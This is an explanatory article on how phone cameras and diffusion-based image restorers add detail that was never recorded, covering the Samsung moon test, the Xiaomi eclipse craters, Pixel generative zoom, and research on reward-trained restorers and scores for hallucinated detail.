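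When Zhang and colleagues instead removed a random half of the pixels, the same setting made both scores worse, and FID rose from 61.4 to 92.2. They explain that the low noise had left a narrow posterior, so accuracy and realism no longer conflicted. That fits the theory, but exact posterior sampling would still have been fully realistic, so the sampler's approximations presumably contributed too. A theorem about the best possible method doesn't guarantee that changing a particular setting will improve either score.

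The same choice exists in image compression, where file size also matters. In Wang, Bi and Zhang (2026), *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion*, the sender transmits a noisy version of the picture and the recipient's software removes the noise. One setting controls how strongly the software removes it, and the result ranges from an approximation of the least-error picture to full realism. Two people using different settings could therefore see different fine detail in the same file, although both have the same information about the scene.

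A user can compare results from different settings, or several random samples, and details that change between versions are probably guesses. Agreement is weaker evidence that a detail is real. Iagaru and colleagues warn that if a model's outputs stray from realistic scenes, the variation between them can be a poor guide to which details are guesses, and a false detail may appear in every version.

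Some controls can be set higher than accuracy or realism justifies. *Bridging Restoration and Generation in One-step Diffusion for Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 1 on which scores for visual quality peak near 0.6. At 0.9 the added details still look plausible but depart from the structure of the true image. The paper therefore recommends going no higher than 0.6.

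In *DetailScale-SR*, Gao, Duan and colleagues (2026) offer a slider for the amount of detail in a restored picture. They made a smoothed copy of each sharp photograph and trained the network to produce mixtures of the two, from 0 (smooth) to 1 (the true photograph). An optional control exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions at a low and a high setting, which can produce richer texture than the true photograph contains. They present this "beyond-reference enhancement" as a feature, and for an illustration or a poster it may well be one. But the only remaining reason to use it is that somebody likes the result, because the added texture moves the picture away from the true image, and if everyone used the control, restored pictures as a group would stop resembling real ones.

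## Phones that add detail the lens did not record

The moon keeps nearly the same face towards the Earth, so every sharp photograph of a full moon shows the same craters in the same places. This makes the moon unusually easy for software to learn, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the craters in a phone's picture came through the lens or from photographs used in training. In March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested this in a simple way, by photographing an image of the moon with hardly any craters left.

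### The Samsung moon test

Samsung introduced 100x "Space Zoom" with the Galaxy S20 Ultra in 2020 and went on to promote its phones' moon pictures. MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* describes a user's test of the feature. The user downloaded a detailed picture of the moon, shrank it to 170 by 170 pixels, clipped the highlights and blurred it. They then displayed it on a monitor and photographed the monitor from a distance with a Samsung phone. The phone's picture showed craters and had considerably more detail than the one on the screen.

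Each step destroyed detail in a different way. The moon is about 3,470 kilometres across, so even if it filled the small picture, each pixel covered about 20 kilometres. At that scale, the picture could show the dark plains and the largest craters but not thousands of smaller ones. Software can partly reverse a blur if it knows what the blur was, but it can't reverse clipping, which turns every tone above a threshold into the same white. Any lunar texture the phone showed in those white areas had to come from somewhere other than the screen.

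Merging frames can't explain this result. Samsung's phones merge many frames of the moon, which can recover real detail when each frame samples slightly different points of a scene. But as a MacRumors reader pointed out, the picture on the monitor was permanently blurred, so every frame recorded the same blur.

In one of two follow-up controls, the same Reddit user photographed a monitor showing a blurred full moon beside a blurred, cropped one. The phone added detail only to the full moon. Both shapes were in the same exposure, so sharpening the whole picture would have changed both. The software must have recognised only the full one as the moon.

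In the other control, the user put a flat grey square on the image of the moon, and the phone gave the square a moon-like texture. A uniform square has no faint detail to strengthen, so the phone must have added the texture. Neither control shows whether the texture came from a stored picture or from a neural network trained on images of the moon.

An earlier test showed that Samsung's phone didn't add craters to every pale round object. According to TechHQ's *Another moon conspiracy*, somebody in 2021 photographed a clove of garlic and a table tennis ball against a black background and could not get the phone to add craters to either. This seemed to clear Samsung, but if the enhancement starts only after the software has recognised the moon, the test doesn't show what happens to objects it does recognise as the moon.

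One person ran these experiments with a monitor and a phone, and the conclusions drawn from them varied in strength. Daring Fireball's headline, *Reddit Post Seemingly Proves That Samsung's Galaxy S-Series 'Moon Photos' Are Fake* (2023), accused the company of lying. The user quoted in the article was more careful, and wrote that the pictures were not necessarily "outright fabrications" but not "entirely genuine" either.

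### What Samsung says it does

Samsung says on a support page updated in April 2024 that its Scene Optimiser feature has recognised the moon since the Galaxy S21. Its engineers trained the feature on moon shapes from full to crescent, and it doesn't work when clouds cover the moon.

Once the software has found the moon, it lowers the brightness so that the surface doesn't wash out. In the early evening, this makes the sky in the picture darker than the real sky. When the owner presses the shutter button, Scene Optimiser checks again whether to enhance the picture. The camera then merges more than ten frames into one picture with less noise. Finally, a neural network removes the remaining noise and, in Samsung's words, will "enhance the details of the image even further". Owners can switch Scene Optimiser off.

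Lowering the brightness and merging frames both help the camera measure the real moon, but the last step is disputed. Samsung responded to the accusations in March 2023 by denying that it overlays images on moon photographs, though Android Authority (2023) found the phrase "detail enhancement" suspicious. Creative Bloq's *This smartphone's solar eclipse fail shows the problem with AI-enhanced photography* reports Samsung's claim that critics have misunderstood the technology and that it only sharpens real detail.

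The denial of pasting may well be true, because a neural network doesn't have to store a photograph of the moon to produce a sharp one. During training, software adjusts the network's numbers until it turns blurry moons into sharp ones. But because the moon always looks much the same, a network that has learned it thoroughly will produce much the same craters as a pasted picture would. The network can adapt them better to the moon's phase and tilt, which is a real advantage, but the distinction matters little to an owner who wants to know what the lens recorded. The claim that the software only sharpens real detail is harder to accept, because it doesn't fit the grey square.

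Samsung could make a better defence by pointing out that the craters are really on the moon. If the network puts them in the right places, the picture is faithful to the object even though much of its detail didn't come from the light that entered the phone. That may be enough for somebody who wants a nice picture of the moon, but the picture is a weak record because it would look the same if the surface had changed. The grey square was a small test of this, and the software added the usual texture even though the surface in front of the camera had changed.

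Samsung also says on the support page that it is improving Scene Optimiser to reduce confusion between the real moon and an image of it. This would make the Reddit test harder to repeat but would not change how the phone processes photos of the real moon.

### Craters on the sun

Some owners of the Xiaomi 17 Ultra, a phone with a camera system developed with Leica, photographed the solar eclipse over Europe on 12 August 2026 and got pictures of a reddish-orange sun covered in craters. Estimbre (2026), in *Bad buzz pour Xiaomi*, quotes Carlos Villasante, a Spanish user who had put a protective filter over the lens. He reported that the phone had detected a bright sphere, switched to its "Supermoon" mode and invented the whole surface.

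The French site Frandroid photographed the eclipse with the Xiaomi, the Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra, the Oppo Find X9 Ultra and the Google Pixel 10 Pro XL, using the same solar filter and procedure for each. Only the Xiaomi put lunar texture on the sun. Notebookcheck's *Quite embarrassing for Leica* reports that the fault also affected the Xiaomi 17 Pro, based on a picture an owner posted on Reddit.

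The best evidence about the cause comes from owners who changed their phones' settings. One owner reported that the false moon stopped appearing after he turned off Supermoon mode, and Villasante took excellent pictures of the same eclipse with manual settings. The lens and sensor could evidently photograph the sun, so the craters came from the processing.

That processing first identifies the subject, then adds the texture that the subject usually has. The Xiaomi wrongly identified the bright disc as the moon, but the second step may have worked exactly as its designers intended, because craters would have suited a real moon. In San Francisco, by contrast, a camera could estimate the colour of the light correctly and still produce grey skies that nobody wanted.

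Digital Camera World's *I can't stop laughing at these failed viral smartphone eclipse photos* explains that a solar filter turns the sun into a dark orange disc. The disc looks a lot like the moon against a black sky, and it becomes a crescent as the real moon covers part of it, which makes the two easy to confuse.

Photos of the sun through a filter are also rare, so they pose the same problem as the orange wood panelling did for white balance. In an ordinary year, software that treated every bright disc in a black sky as the moon would almost always be right, but on the evening of the eclipse, nearly everyone in Spain who photographed a bright disc was photographing the sun.

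The phone could have avoided the error by checking the date, which it already had, against an astronomical table. A solar eclipse happens only when the moon is between the Earth and the sun, with its sunlit side facing away from us, so a bright moon can't be in the sky at the same time. Samsung's experimental white balance already uses the date and location to work out when the sun sets, so a phone could easily make this kind of check.

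The other three phones' good results show only that their software didn't misidentify this sun as the moon. Those phones may still add texture to photos of the moon. If the Xiaomi had applied the same texture to the real moon a fortnight later, few owners would have noticed anything wrong.

Notebookcheck, Creative Bloq and Digital Camera World quote no explanation from Xiaomi, so it is unclear whether the phone pasted a stored texture or generated one. TuttoAndroid's *La guida Xiaomi per fotografare la Luna durante le eclissi* (2026) summarises a guide to photographing lunar eclipses that the company had published in July. In the guide, the photographer Andrea Rotili recommends the manual "Pro" mode, raw files, low sensitivity and exposures of a thousandth of a second or less, so that the craters aren't overexposed. These settings would probably have prevented the problem in August, and they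 capture some real craters because the phone has a good telephoto lens and the moon is brightly lit.

### A zoom that can add detail to almost anything

In August 2025, Google released a feature on the Pixel 10 Pro that adds detail to almost any distant scene, whereas a moon mode works only on the moon. Google first called the feature Pro Res Zoom and later shortened the name to Pro Zoom. It starts when the user zooms in past 30x and works up to 100x.

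Most of the magnification at 100x comes from cropping. The Pixel 10 Pro's telephoto camera magnifies 5x, so a 100x picture uses a twentieth of the frame's width and height, or 1/400 of its area. For illustration, the table assumes a 5x camera that records 48 million pixels and a finished picture of 12 million.

| Zoom | Share of the frame used | Recorded pixels | Finished pixels for each recorded one |
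|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1/4 | 12,000,000 | 1 |
| 30x | 1/36 | 1,333,000 | 9 |
| 100x | 1/400 | 120,000 | 100 |
| 120x | 1/576 | 83,000 | 144 |

At zoom levels up to 30x, Google's Pixel phones get extra detail mainly by recording more data. Google's *How Pixel's AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* explains that the camera takes a burst of pictures, and the natural shake of the owner's hand shifts each frame slightly, so the burst captures more detail than one picture could. Beyond 30x, there is too little additional detail to capture this way, and the phone uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many AI image generators.

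Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to sharp photographs, from a light speckle to something like the static on an old television. The model learns to estimate the clean picture from the noisy one. For restoration, it also receives a degraded copy of the photograph, so it learns which sharp pictures tend to go with which blurry ones.

The trained model typically starts with noise and the blurry picture. It estimates a clean image, removes part of the noise, and repeats this many times. The early rounds set the large shapes, and the later ones add texture such as leaves or fur. The blurry picture limits what can appear, but where it allows several possibilities, the model produces one that looks likely.

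Google's version takes two shortcuts. Isaac Reynolds, a product manager for the Pixel camera, said in *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera* that it is a *latent* diffusion model. Such a model works on a compressed description of the picture and expands the result into pixels at the end. Google's model also removes the noise in a single step, according to the company's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*. Reynolds said that early versions took about a minute on the phone, and that his team had cut this to four or five seconds.

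Google's post openly explains that the software uses the shapes and colours that are there and then "fills in the rest of the missing information". It describes the result as a combination of captured data and details that the sensor "couldn't physically capture on its own". The store page for the newer phone is less clear, because it calls 30x the end of the "optical range" just after explaining that zoom up to 30x depends on bursts and software.

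### Why the zoom leaves people alone

When the software detects a person in the picture, it enhances everything else and leaves the person as the camera recorded them. Johnson approves, partly because she doesn't want a phone to hallucinate different features onto her face.

Android Authority demonstrated the danger with a different diffusion model. Its writer enlarged the same low-resolution, computer-generated face threefold in eight separate runs with identical settings. The results differed slightly in the eyes, eyebrows, hairline and shape of the face, so they looked like eight similar people. Any of them could pass as a sharper version of the small picture, and there was no way to tell from that picture which was right. The trade-off between distortion and realism would lead one to expect this loss of accuracy when a model adds realistic detail.

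The model can also get a tree wrong, but people mind this less than errors in a face. If it puts a branch slightly to the left of where it grew, the tree is still recognisable, whereas a small change to somebody's eyes can make them look like a different person. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* recommends the zoom for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks. Fur, leaves and stone suit it well because they can look acceptable in so many ways. A wrong guess about them is therefore harmless for most purposes, and also almost impossible to spot.

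Software that avoids enhancing people must first recognise them. It might mistake a distant figure who covers only a few pixels for a post and enhance the figure as one. How often this happens is unclear.

### Good samples and bad ones

Google's promotional examples, which include a deer and an egret, look very good. Some independent users were just as impressed. A writer for Android Authority photographed a distant scene at 100x and called the result "very accurate", but also described it as "a scene that I could hardly see with my own eyes". The picture may have been accurate, but someone would have had to view the scene from closer or through a better lens to check.

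Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* compares pictures of the moon taken with a Pixel 10 Pro XL and with a smart telescope. The phone had added a realistic amount of definition to an out-of-focus picture, and many of the craters were convincing but not entirely accurate. A network trained specially on the moon could have memorised where the craters are, but a general model may have learned only what craters tend to look like, so it can draw convincing ones in slightly wrong places.

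Other early results were poor. Android Authority's *The first Pixel 10 Pro Res Zoom samples show up online* (2025) called them "pretty bad", but described the feature as suited to cityscapes. PhoneArena describes a user's picture whose enhanced version contained text unrelated to the text in the original. In Android Authority's (2025) first-week poll, the option that the feature seemed good received only 15.3% of almost 2,000 votes. The voters chose to take part and judged a handful of early samples, so the poll mostly shows that the feature made a bad first impression on enthusiasts.

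### What changed with the Pixel 11 Pro

The Pixel 11 Pro, released in August 2026, extends the zoom range from 100x to 120x and has a newer processor, the Tensor G6, and an upgraded telephoto camera. *Google Pixel 11 Pro and Pro XL hands-on* (Rutherford, 2026) reports two new camera sensors. Past 30x, the phone still takes several frames and then, in Google's words, uses generative AI to "rebuild the distant image with new, detail-rich pixels". Google mainly describes the phone's range and hardware, so it is hard to tell how much the AI model has improved.

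The two changes that Google does describe, a brighter telephoto camera and a higher maximum zoom, work against each other. The brighter camera gives the model more recorded information at any given zoom. But if the lens has the same magnification as before, a picture at 120x uses about 31% less of the frame than one at 100x, which offsets some of that benefit. A picture at 60x should therefore depend more on measurement than one from the old phone did, but this may not be true at 120x.

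In *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, Bhutani (2026) describes a week with the phone in Delhi. From across a large park, he could barely make out the sign on a stone building, but the zoom made the lettering readable at less than the full 120x. At a 500-year-old step well, the zoom let him see the grooves of a floral carving above an arch. But when he zoomed in on the stone building's windows, the picture showed a faint pattern in the panes, and when he looked more closely at the real windows, he saw that they had none.

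The text on a can photographed from across a dim room came out as gibberish, and so did a road sign in poor light. Bhutani explains that the edges of small print are hard to find in a low-resolution picture, while the software can recognise and sharpen the large shapes of a building.

People also find errors most easily in text, because very few arrangements of strokes make a word. The model can get the leaves around a sign just as wrong as the letters on it, and they will still look like leaves. The number of garbled signs in a set of samples is therefore a poor measure of how much else in those pictures is invented. A better model might also make text more deceptive, by turning an unreadable label into a readable one with the wrong word. Bhutani's windows are likewise more worrying than his can, since he learned about the pattern only by checking.

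### Is it still a photograph?

Reynolds sees generative zoom as a continuation of earlier phone photography. Phone cameras have long used algorithms to identify subjects and improve detail, and engineers reduce the unwanted artifacts these produce in later versions. "Generative AI is just a different algorithm with different artifacts", he told Johnson, adding that diffusion models are good at getting rid of artifacts. In his view the result is "just a picture" and doesn't change what people expect from a camera.

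He is right that there is no clear line between measuring and guessing. A phone computes most of the colour values in any photograph from neighbouring pixels, and ordinary digital zoom also has to fill gaps. His comparison is weakest on artifacts. When an older zoom lacked information, the picture turned blurry or blocky, and the owner could see that detail was missing. A diffusion model's mistakes look like parts of the scene, such as a pattern on a window. Removing the visible artifacts therefore also removes the viewer's main warning that some of the detail is guesswork.

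The novelist John Scalzi makes a sharper version of this complaint in Six Colors' *When your camera's zoom is an AI illustration* (2025). He objects that the software makes up plausible details instead of bringing out details that are there. This is close to Google's own description of what happens at 100x, but it doesn't apply to the whole picture, because the model starts from real shapes and colours. Bhutani could read the sign in the park because the lens had recorded enough of it. The same picture can contain a sign that the camera recorded and a window pattern that it didn't, with nothing to show which is which.

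The disagreement is partly about what people want a photograph for. Google's page promises to turn impossible shots into "treasured memories", and Digital Camera World argues that generative AI "shouldn't be trusted inside the devices that capture memories". Somebody who saw a deer across a valley may simply want a pleasant reminder of it, and for that purpose typical deer fur is as good as the real animal's. It would be a mistake to dismiss this, since most holiday pictures have no other job. The same picture would be a bad way to identify the deer by its markings. (The phone does save the unenhanced version too, so an owner who knows about the feature can compare them.)

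Not every owner knows that the phone adds detail. In *Pixel 11 Pro Owners Are Roasting Its AI Pro Zoom Feature*, Kellen (2026) describes how owners posted crisp pictures of the partial lunar eclipse in late August 2026, a few weeks after the phone appeared. Many of them were convinced that they now had the best camera, and other Pixel owners spent the following days mocking them. Kellen had found a year earlier that the zoom mostly just cleaned pictures up, but he still leans towards thinking these are not real photographs.

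The episode counts against the argument that a keepsake only has to please. The owners had very pleasing pictures of the moon, but could have downloaded better ones in seconds. They were proud of their own pictures because they believed their phones had recorded them.

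## Training image restorers on quality scores, and measuring what they invent

People are the natural judges of whether one version of a restoration model works better than another, but development can involve many thousands of pictures, so engineers use scorers, programs that give each picture a number. Many engineers now also use a scorer as a reward model, training the restorer to produce pictures that score higher. Whether this makes the pictures more faithful, meaning closer to what a better camera would have recorded, depends on what information the scorer receives.

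### Scoring with and without the true image

A full-reference scorer compares the restored picture with the true one. The true one is usually a sharp photograph that researchers blur and shrink before running the software on the result. The simplest scorer, PSNR, puts the average squared error on a logarithmic scale, where halving the error adds about 3 decibels. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. LPIPS runs both pictures through an image-recognition network and measures how far apart the network's internal values are, so a lower LPIPS is better.

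These scorers detect false details but measure their importance poorly. If a restorer draws every blade of grass slightly to one side of its true position, a pixel-by-pixel comparison counts a large error that no viewer would notice, and a smooth green blur can score better. Song, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *RefReward-SR*, add that the reference photographs sometimes have flaws, which a restorer trained to match them will reproduce.

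A no-reference scorer takes only the finished picture as input, so it can score any picture, even one with no true image to compare against, such as a phone photo. MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE are neural networks that were trained on photographs people had rated. CLIP-IQA uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to measure whether a picture fits the words "good photo" better than "bad photo".

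These scores cannot distinguish a correct detail from a convincing wrong one. If the software turns the smudged digit, which could be a 3 or an 8, into a crisp 3, the scorer receives the same picture whichever digit the writer wrote, so it must give the same score. A better scorer would have the same problem. In practice, wrong details are often badly drawn too, so the scores do carry some information about accuracy, but they carry less as restorers get better at drawing convincing details.

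### When the score becomes the goal

Reward training usually starts with a diffusion model that can already enlarge pictures. The model restores a blurry photograph, the scorer rates the result, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to raise the rating. One method, REFL, traces the rating back through the scorer to calculate how each pixel affects it. Another, GRPO, generates several restorations of the same photograph and makes the model more likely to produce the ones with above-average ratings. A third, DPO, uses pairs of better and worse results.

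All three methods raise the score in any way available. Some changes improve the picture, while others only exploit a quirk of the scorer, a problem known as reward hacking. These quirks are hard to predict because the scorer learned from ordinary photographs, and a restorer in training can produce textures unlike anything in them.

In *FinPercep-RM*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained three diffusion restorers with CLIP-IQA as the reward and tested them on four sets of photographs, enlarged fourfold. The table gives the results for one restorer, DIT4SR, on one of the sets. The last column gives its results with a new scorer they designed as a fix.

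| Measure | Before reward training | CLIP-IQA as reward | New scorer as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA (higher is better) | 0.550 | 0.596 | 0.598 |
| MUSIQ (higher is better) | 68.07 | 66.79 | 70.89 |
| MANIQA (higher is better) | 0.661 | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| LIQE (higher is better) | 3.98 | 3.86 | 4.29 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.319 | 0.332 | 0.302 |

Training restorers with CLIP-IQA as the reward raised their CLIP-IQA scores but made every other measure worse. This happened in all twelve combinations of restorer and photograph set, although only six had the true images needed to compute LPIPS. Switching from REFL to DPO or GRPO didn't help, which suggests that the problem was the reward rather than the training method.

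Liu and colleagues describe obvious local artefacts and an unrealistic, "painterly" look, similar to the "oil painting" artefacts that Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) mention in *Flash-DMD* from earlier reward training of fast text-to-image models. The other scorers registered the damage only faintly, because each sums up a whole picture in one number. MUSIQ, for example, fell by between 1% and 2.5%. In a separate check, CLIP-IQA and MANIQA gave nearly the same score to a picture and to a subtly distorted copy that people rated much lower.

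### A map of local defects

The new scorer estimates a picture's overall quality and where its defects are. To train it, Liu and colleagues took sharp photographs from the internet, degraded them, and restored them with existing diffusion models. They then pasted parts of each restored picture into the sharp original, cutting some patches in random shapes and others along the outlines of objects. This produced 30,000 mixed pictures in which the location of every restored patch was known.

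For each mixed picture, software mapped how much each part differed from the original photograph, combining differences in pixel values with differences in the internal values of DINOv3, another image-recognition network. The scorer learned to predict this map from the mixed picture alone, and its overall score depends on the map. It also learned to rank the original above the mixed picture, and the mixed picture above the fully restored one.

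The more detailed reward made training unstable, because small local flaws caused large swings in the score. Liu and colleagues therefore began with plain CLIP-IQA, then introduced more elaborate versions of their scorer in stages. When they used the full scorer from the start, the final MUSIQ score on one set was 71.98 instead of 73.46.

In a user study, people preferred DIT4SR trained with the new scorer to the original DIT4SR for realism in 78.9% of comparisons and for fidelity in 76.8%. The new version also beat three other restorers, with 72.6% to 85.3% of the votes. The study did not include the version trained on CLIP-IQA, so it shows that training with the new scorer improves a restorer but doesn't measure how much people disliked the painterly pictures.

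The new scorer learned from comparisons with true images, but in use it receives only the restored output. Suppose a restored patch shows a convincing brick wall with the bricks in the wrong places. The training map marks these bricks as defects because they differ from the original, but a photograph of a real wall with the same bricks would look identical and have no marks. The scorer can learn common signs of bad restoration, such as smeared texture or an eye that doesn't match the rest of the face, but not where the original bricks were. Because it learned to rank real photographs above restored ones, it measures realism more than fidelity. The improvement in LPIPS is better evidence of fidelity, since LPIPS compares the output with the true image.

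### Giving the scorer the blurry picture

Song and colleagues, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the phone maker OPPO, give their scorer both the low-resolution input and the restored picture. The scorer can then penalise a restoration that turns a blurry tiger into a cat, or a brick wall into smooth concrete.

The training data consist of 4,699 groups of pictures. Each group has one blurry photograph and four sharp candidates, drawn from the outputs of eight restorers and the true image. At least three people ranked the candidates in each group by how well they agreed with the blurry photograph and how natural they looked. Song and colleagues rejected about half of the applicants for this work because their rankings differed too much from those of experts. They then trained Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that accepts both pictures and text, to reproduce the rankings.

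In 200 test groups, the scorer ranked pairs of candidates the same way as a human annotator 85.0% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (84.7%). The rate was 62.5% for LPIPS, 60.9% for MUSIQ and 54.0% for CLIP-IQA. When some candidates came from restorers that were not in the training data, the scorer's agreement with annotators fell to 80.2%, but the annotators' agreement with one another also fell to 81.8%.

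Song and colleagues next trained a restorer on a reward that combined their own scorer, LPIPS, and a no-reference scorer called DEQA. Leaving out their own scorer raised MUSIQ from 71.70 to 73.48 and CLIP-IQA from 0.701 to 0.724. Three of the other four no-reference scores also rose. But shapes became twisted and some content changed meaning, so an engineer who looked only at those scores would probably have chosen the worse restorer.

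A restorer could score well by exploiting the researchers' own scorer, so they asked 15 volunteers to judge the finished system on 20 images. It won 72.7% of its comparisons, while a version of the same base model trained by DPO won 67.1%. With so few images, the gap is only weak evidence that the finished system is better.

The blurry picture helps with some errors but not others. It can't expose a false detail that would have produced the same blurry picture.

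The rankings also combine fidelity with taste, as the photographer's white-balance labels did. Annotators sometimes had to choose between a realistic picture that strayed from the blurry input and a faithful one with visible artefacts. They were told to decide which flaw was less acceptable and record a single ranking, so the scorer can't learn how much weight each consideration received. Annotators preferred the output of one restorer, HYPIR, to the real photograph in 12.8% of comparisons, and the output of another, LucidFlux, in 14.2%. These were reasonable choices, because the annotators did not know which candidate was real and some real photographs may have been slightly blurred or noisy. But a restorer trained on such choices can sometimes be rewarded more for an output that differs from the real photograph than for one that matches it.

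### Scenes that ought to look unpleasant

Reward models trained on taste can also be biased about content. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with text-to-image generators in *Position*, a paper arguing against a universal aesthetic standard. They had a language model rewrite 300 captions of everyday photographs so that each asked for two to four qualities that a published guide for raters treats as bad, such as dim light, blur or a bleak mood. The generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewrite.

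Guo and colleagues gave several reward models the rewritten caption and both pictures. A reward model that followed the caption should have scored the unpleasant picture higher whenever it matched the caption better. A large language model judged which picture matched better, and its judgements agreed well with human ones (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

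| Scorer | Trained on human preferences? | Chose the picture that matched the caption |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | yes | 38.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | yes | 56.5% |
| ImageReward | yes | 76.2% |
| PickScore | yes | 85.1% |
| CLIP-L | no | 91.3% |
| BLIP-L | no | 96.5% |

One caption described a dimly lit street with a barely visible red bus, evoking loneliness. HPSv3 gave 11.89 to the dark picture that matched and 14.56 to an ordinary picture of a bus. The captions were not too difficult, since CLIP and BLIP, older models that only match pictures with text, nearly always chose correctly. But the published figures imply that the unpleasant picture was the right answer in almost every pair, so a scorer that simply favoured ugly pictures would have done just as well. Even so, HPSv3 was wrong most of the time, choosing the more attractive picture when the caption described the other one.

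Models trained on such rewards can pick up the bias. DanceFlux is a version of the Flux image generator trained partly on HPSv2.1. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the unpleasant caption matched that caption no better than the picture it made from the ordinary caption did.

Guo and colleagues also used HPSv3 to score real art. It gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while attractive AI-generated pictures typically receive 10 to 15. HPSv3's training data was mostly photographs and AI-generated images, so part of the gap may reflect how few paintings it contained. Guo and colleagues accept this but argue that, whatever the cause, a generator trained on those scores will produce fewer pictures like *The Scream*.

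Guo and colleagues argue that a default should give way when the user has explicitly asked for something else, even if pleasing most people is a sensible product decision. Pointing a camera at a soot-covered street is also a request for a picture of that street, even though the camera's owner types no caption. HPSv3 would reward a restorer for cleaning up the soot, but the experiments did not include restoration, so whether a restorer trained on it would do so is untested.

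### A score for invented detail

The scorers so far mix invented detail with other faults, such as noise and blur. *Hallucination Score* (2025), from the University of Waterloo and Samsung's AI centre in Toronto, tries to measure it separately. Its definition has two parts:

1. Anything in the restored picture that could not plausibly have been present in the low-resolution input is a hallucination.
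2. Anything that differs from the true image is a hallucination to the extent that a viewer would recognise it as anomalous.

Feathers on a stone, a distorted face or garbled text therefore count heavily, a slightly different leaf texture counts for little, and blur does not count at all.

To apply the definition, the team gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the low-resolution input, the restored picture, the true image and written instructions. GPT-4o rated each restored picture from 1 (severe hallucinations) to 5 (none). As a check, 11 people used the same scale to rate 276 pictures, made by restoring 92 scenes with each of three diffusion models. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by about as much as an individual person's did. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the human average was 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

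That is a moderate match, and a test by Song and colleagues gives another reason for caution. GPT-5.2, a much newer model, agreed with human annotators on only 52.5% of pairs. General-purpose models often gave similar candidates identical scores, which counted against the models. However, the models in this test had a harder task because they did not receive the true image.

The Samsung and Waterloo team then had GPT-4o score four restorers' versions of 3,000 image crops and compared its scores with standard measures. In the table, a positive correlation means pictures that do better on the standard measure tend to have fewer hallucinations.

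| Measure | Uses the true image? | Correlation with the Hallucination Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | yes | 0.25 |
| SSIM | yes | 0.22 |
| LPIPS | yes | 0.17 |
| DISTS, a measure similar to LPIPS | yes | 0.02 |
| MUSIQ | no | −0.23 |
| Difference in CLIP's internal values | yes | 0.35 |

Even the best of these correlations is weak. Noise in GPT-4o's ratings could be part of the reason, since it would make every measure look less closely related to hallucination than it is. Noise would not explain MUSIQ's negative correlation, which is more likely to arise because blurry pictures have low MUSIQ scores and few hallucinations, while diffusion models add sharp detail that raises both.

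One experiment shows that the usual scores can be misleading. The team trained SeeSR, a diffusion restorer, with a reward for low squared error and a high MUSIQ score. At one setting, PSNR, a full-reference score, improved from 23.68 to 25.63 decibels, and MUSIQ, a no-reference score, improved from 68.67 to 75.0. But the Hallucination Score fell from 2.99 to 1.61, close to the worst possible. LPIPS also worsened, rising from 0.319 to 0.435.

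A different reward worked better. It measured how similar the restored and true pictures were in the internal values of DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3, and added a small contribution from MUSIQ. This raised SeeSR's Hallucination Score to 3.85 and its MUSIQ score slightly, to 70.33, while PSNR fell a little. The team chose DINOv2 because its values tracked GPT-4o's ratings relatively well, so the higher Hallucination Score comes partly from training towards the test. The improvement in LPIPS, from 0.319 to 0.255, is more independent evidence.

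### False details that look natural

Under the second part of the definition, an error is more serious if a viewer would find it odd. This is reasonable for a phone maker, whose customers will complain about a melted face but not a misplaced leaf. It works less well for pictures that people use as records.

Suppose a surveyor receives two restored photographs of the same cracked wall. In the first, part of the plaster looks like melted plastic. The second looks natural, but it shows a hairline crack to the left of the window when the real one is to the right. Under the definition, the first picture has the worse hallucination. But the surveyor will notice the flaw at once and ask for another photograph, whereas the second picture could lead to a repair in the wrong place. In a record, false detail that nobody finds odd is the most dangerous kind, because nothing prompts anyone to check it.

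The scoring system is somewhat stricter than this example suggests. GPT-4o compares each restored picture with the true image and is instructed to penalise any added detail that changes the meaning of the scene, so a neatly drawn wrong word on a sign should lose points. The gap is in details that matter to some viewers but not others. Most people see a crack as texture, and GPT-4o is instructed to treat small differences in texture as minimal. According to the supplement to *Hallucination Score*, the paper's training method reduces only implausible hallucinations, and plausible ones may remain.

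The first part of the definition avoids this problem, because content that contradicts the input is a hallucination however natural it looks. But as with the blurry picture in Song's scorer, that part applies only when something contradicts the input.

### Making false details on purpose

In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) divide errors in medical and other high-stakes images the same way. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the measurement. If software blurred and shrank the restored picture to reproduce the scan's loss of detail, the result would not match what the scanner recorded. An extrinsic hallucination passes this test but is still wrong, so finding it requires the true image or other knowledge of the subject.

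Testing a measure of hallucination requires images with the false details already marked, and people are bad at marking them. When two experts marked false regions in 50 images, they agreed poorly (kappa = 0.30). Kim and colleagues therefore created the false details themselves, so they knew where each one was.

Kim and colleagues used a diffusion model that restores a brain scan in many small steps, each making the picture agree more closely with the measurement. To create an intrinsic hallucination, they reversed that adjustment inside a chosen patch. To create an extrinsic one, they kept the picture in agreement with the measurement but pushed the patch away from the true image. The diffusion model's prior kept the result looking like a brain. They made three restorations of each of 1,450 scan images, one ordinary, one with intrinsic errors and one with extrinsic errors, for a total of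 4,350.

The false details were convincing enough that two experts, shown a mixture of altered and ordinary restorations, told them apart correctly 50.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The errors were also large. Within the altered patches, the overlap between tissue regions in the restored and true images fell from 0.86 to about 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Version | Average squared error against the measurement | Average squared error against the true image |
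|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restoration | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 0.003 | 0.041 |

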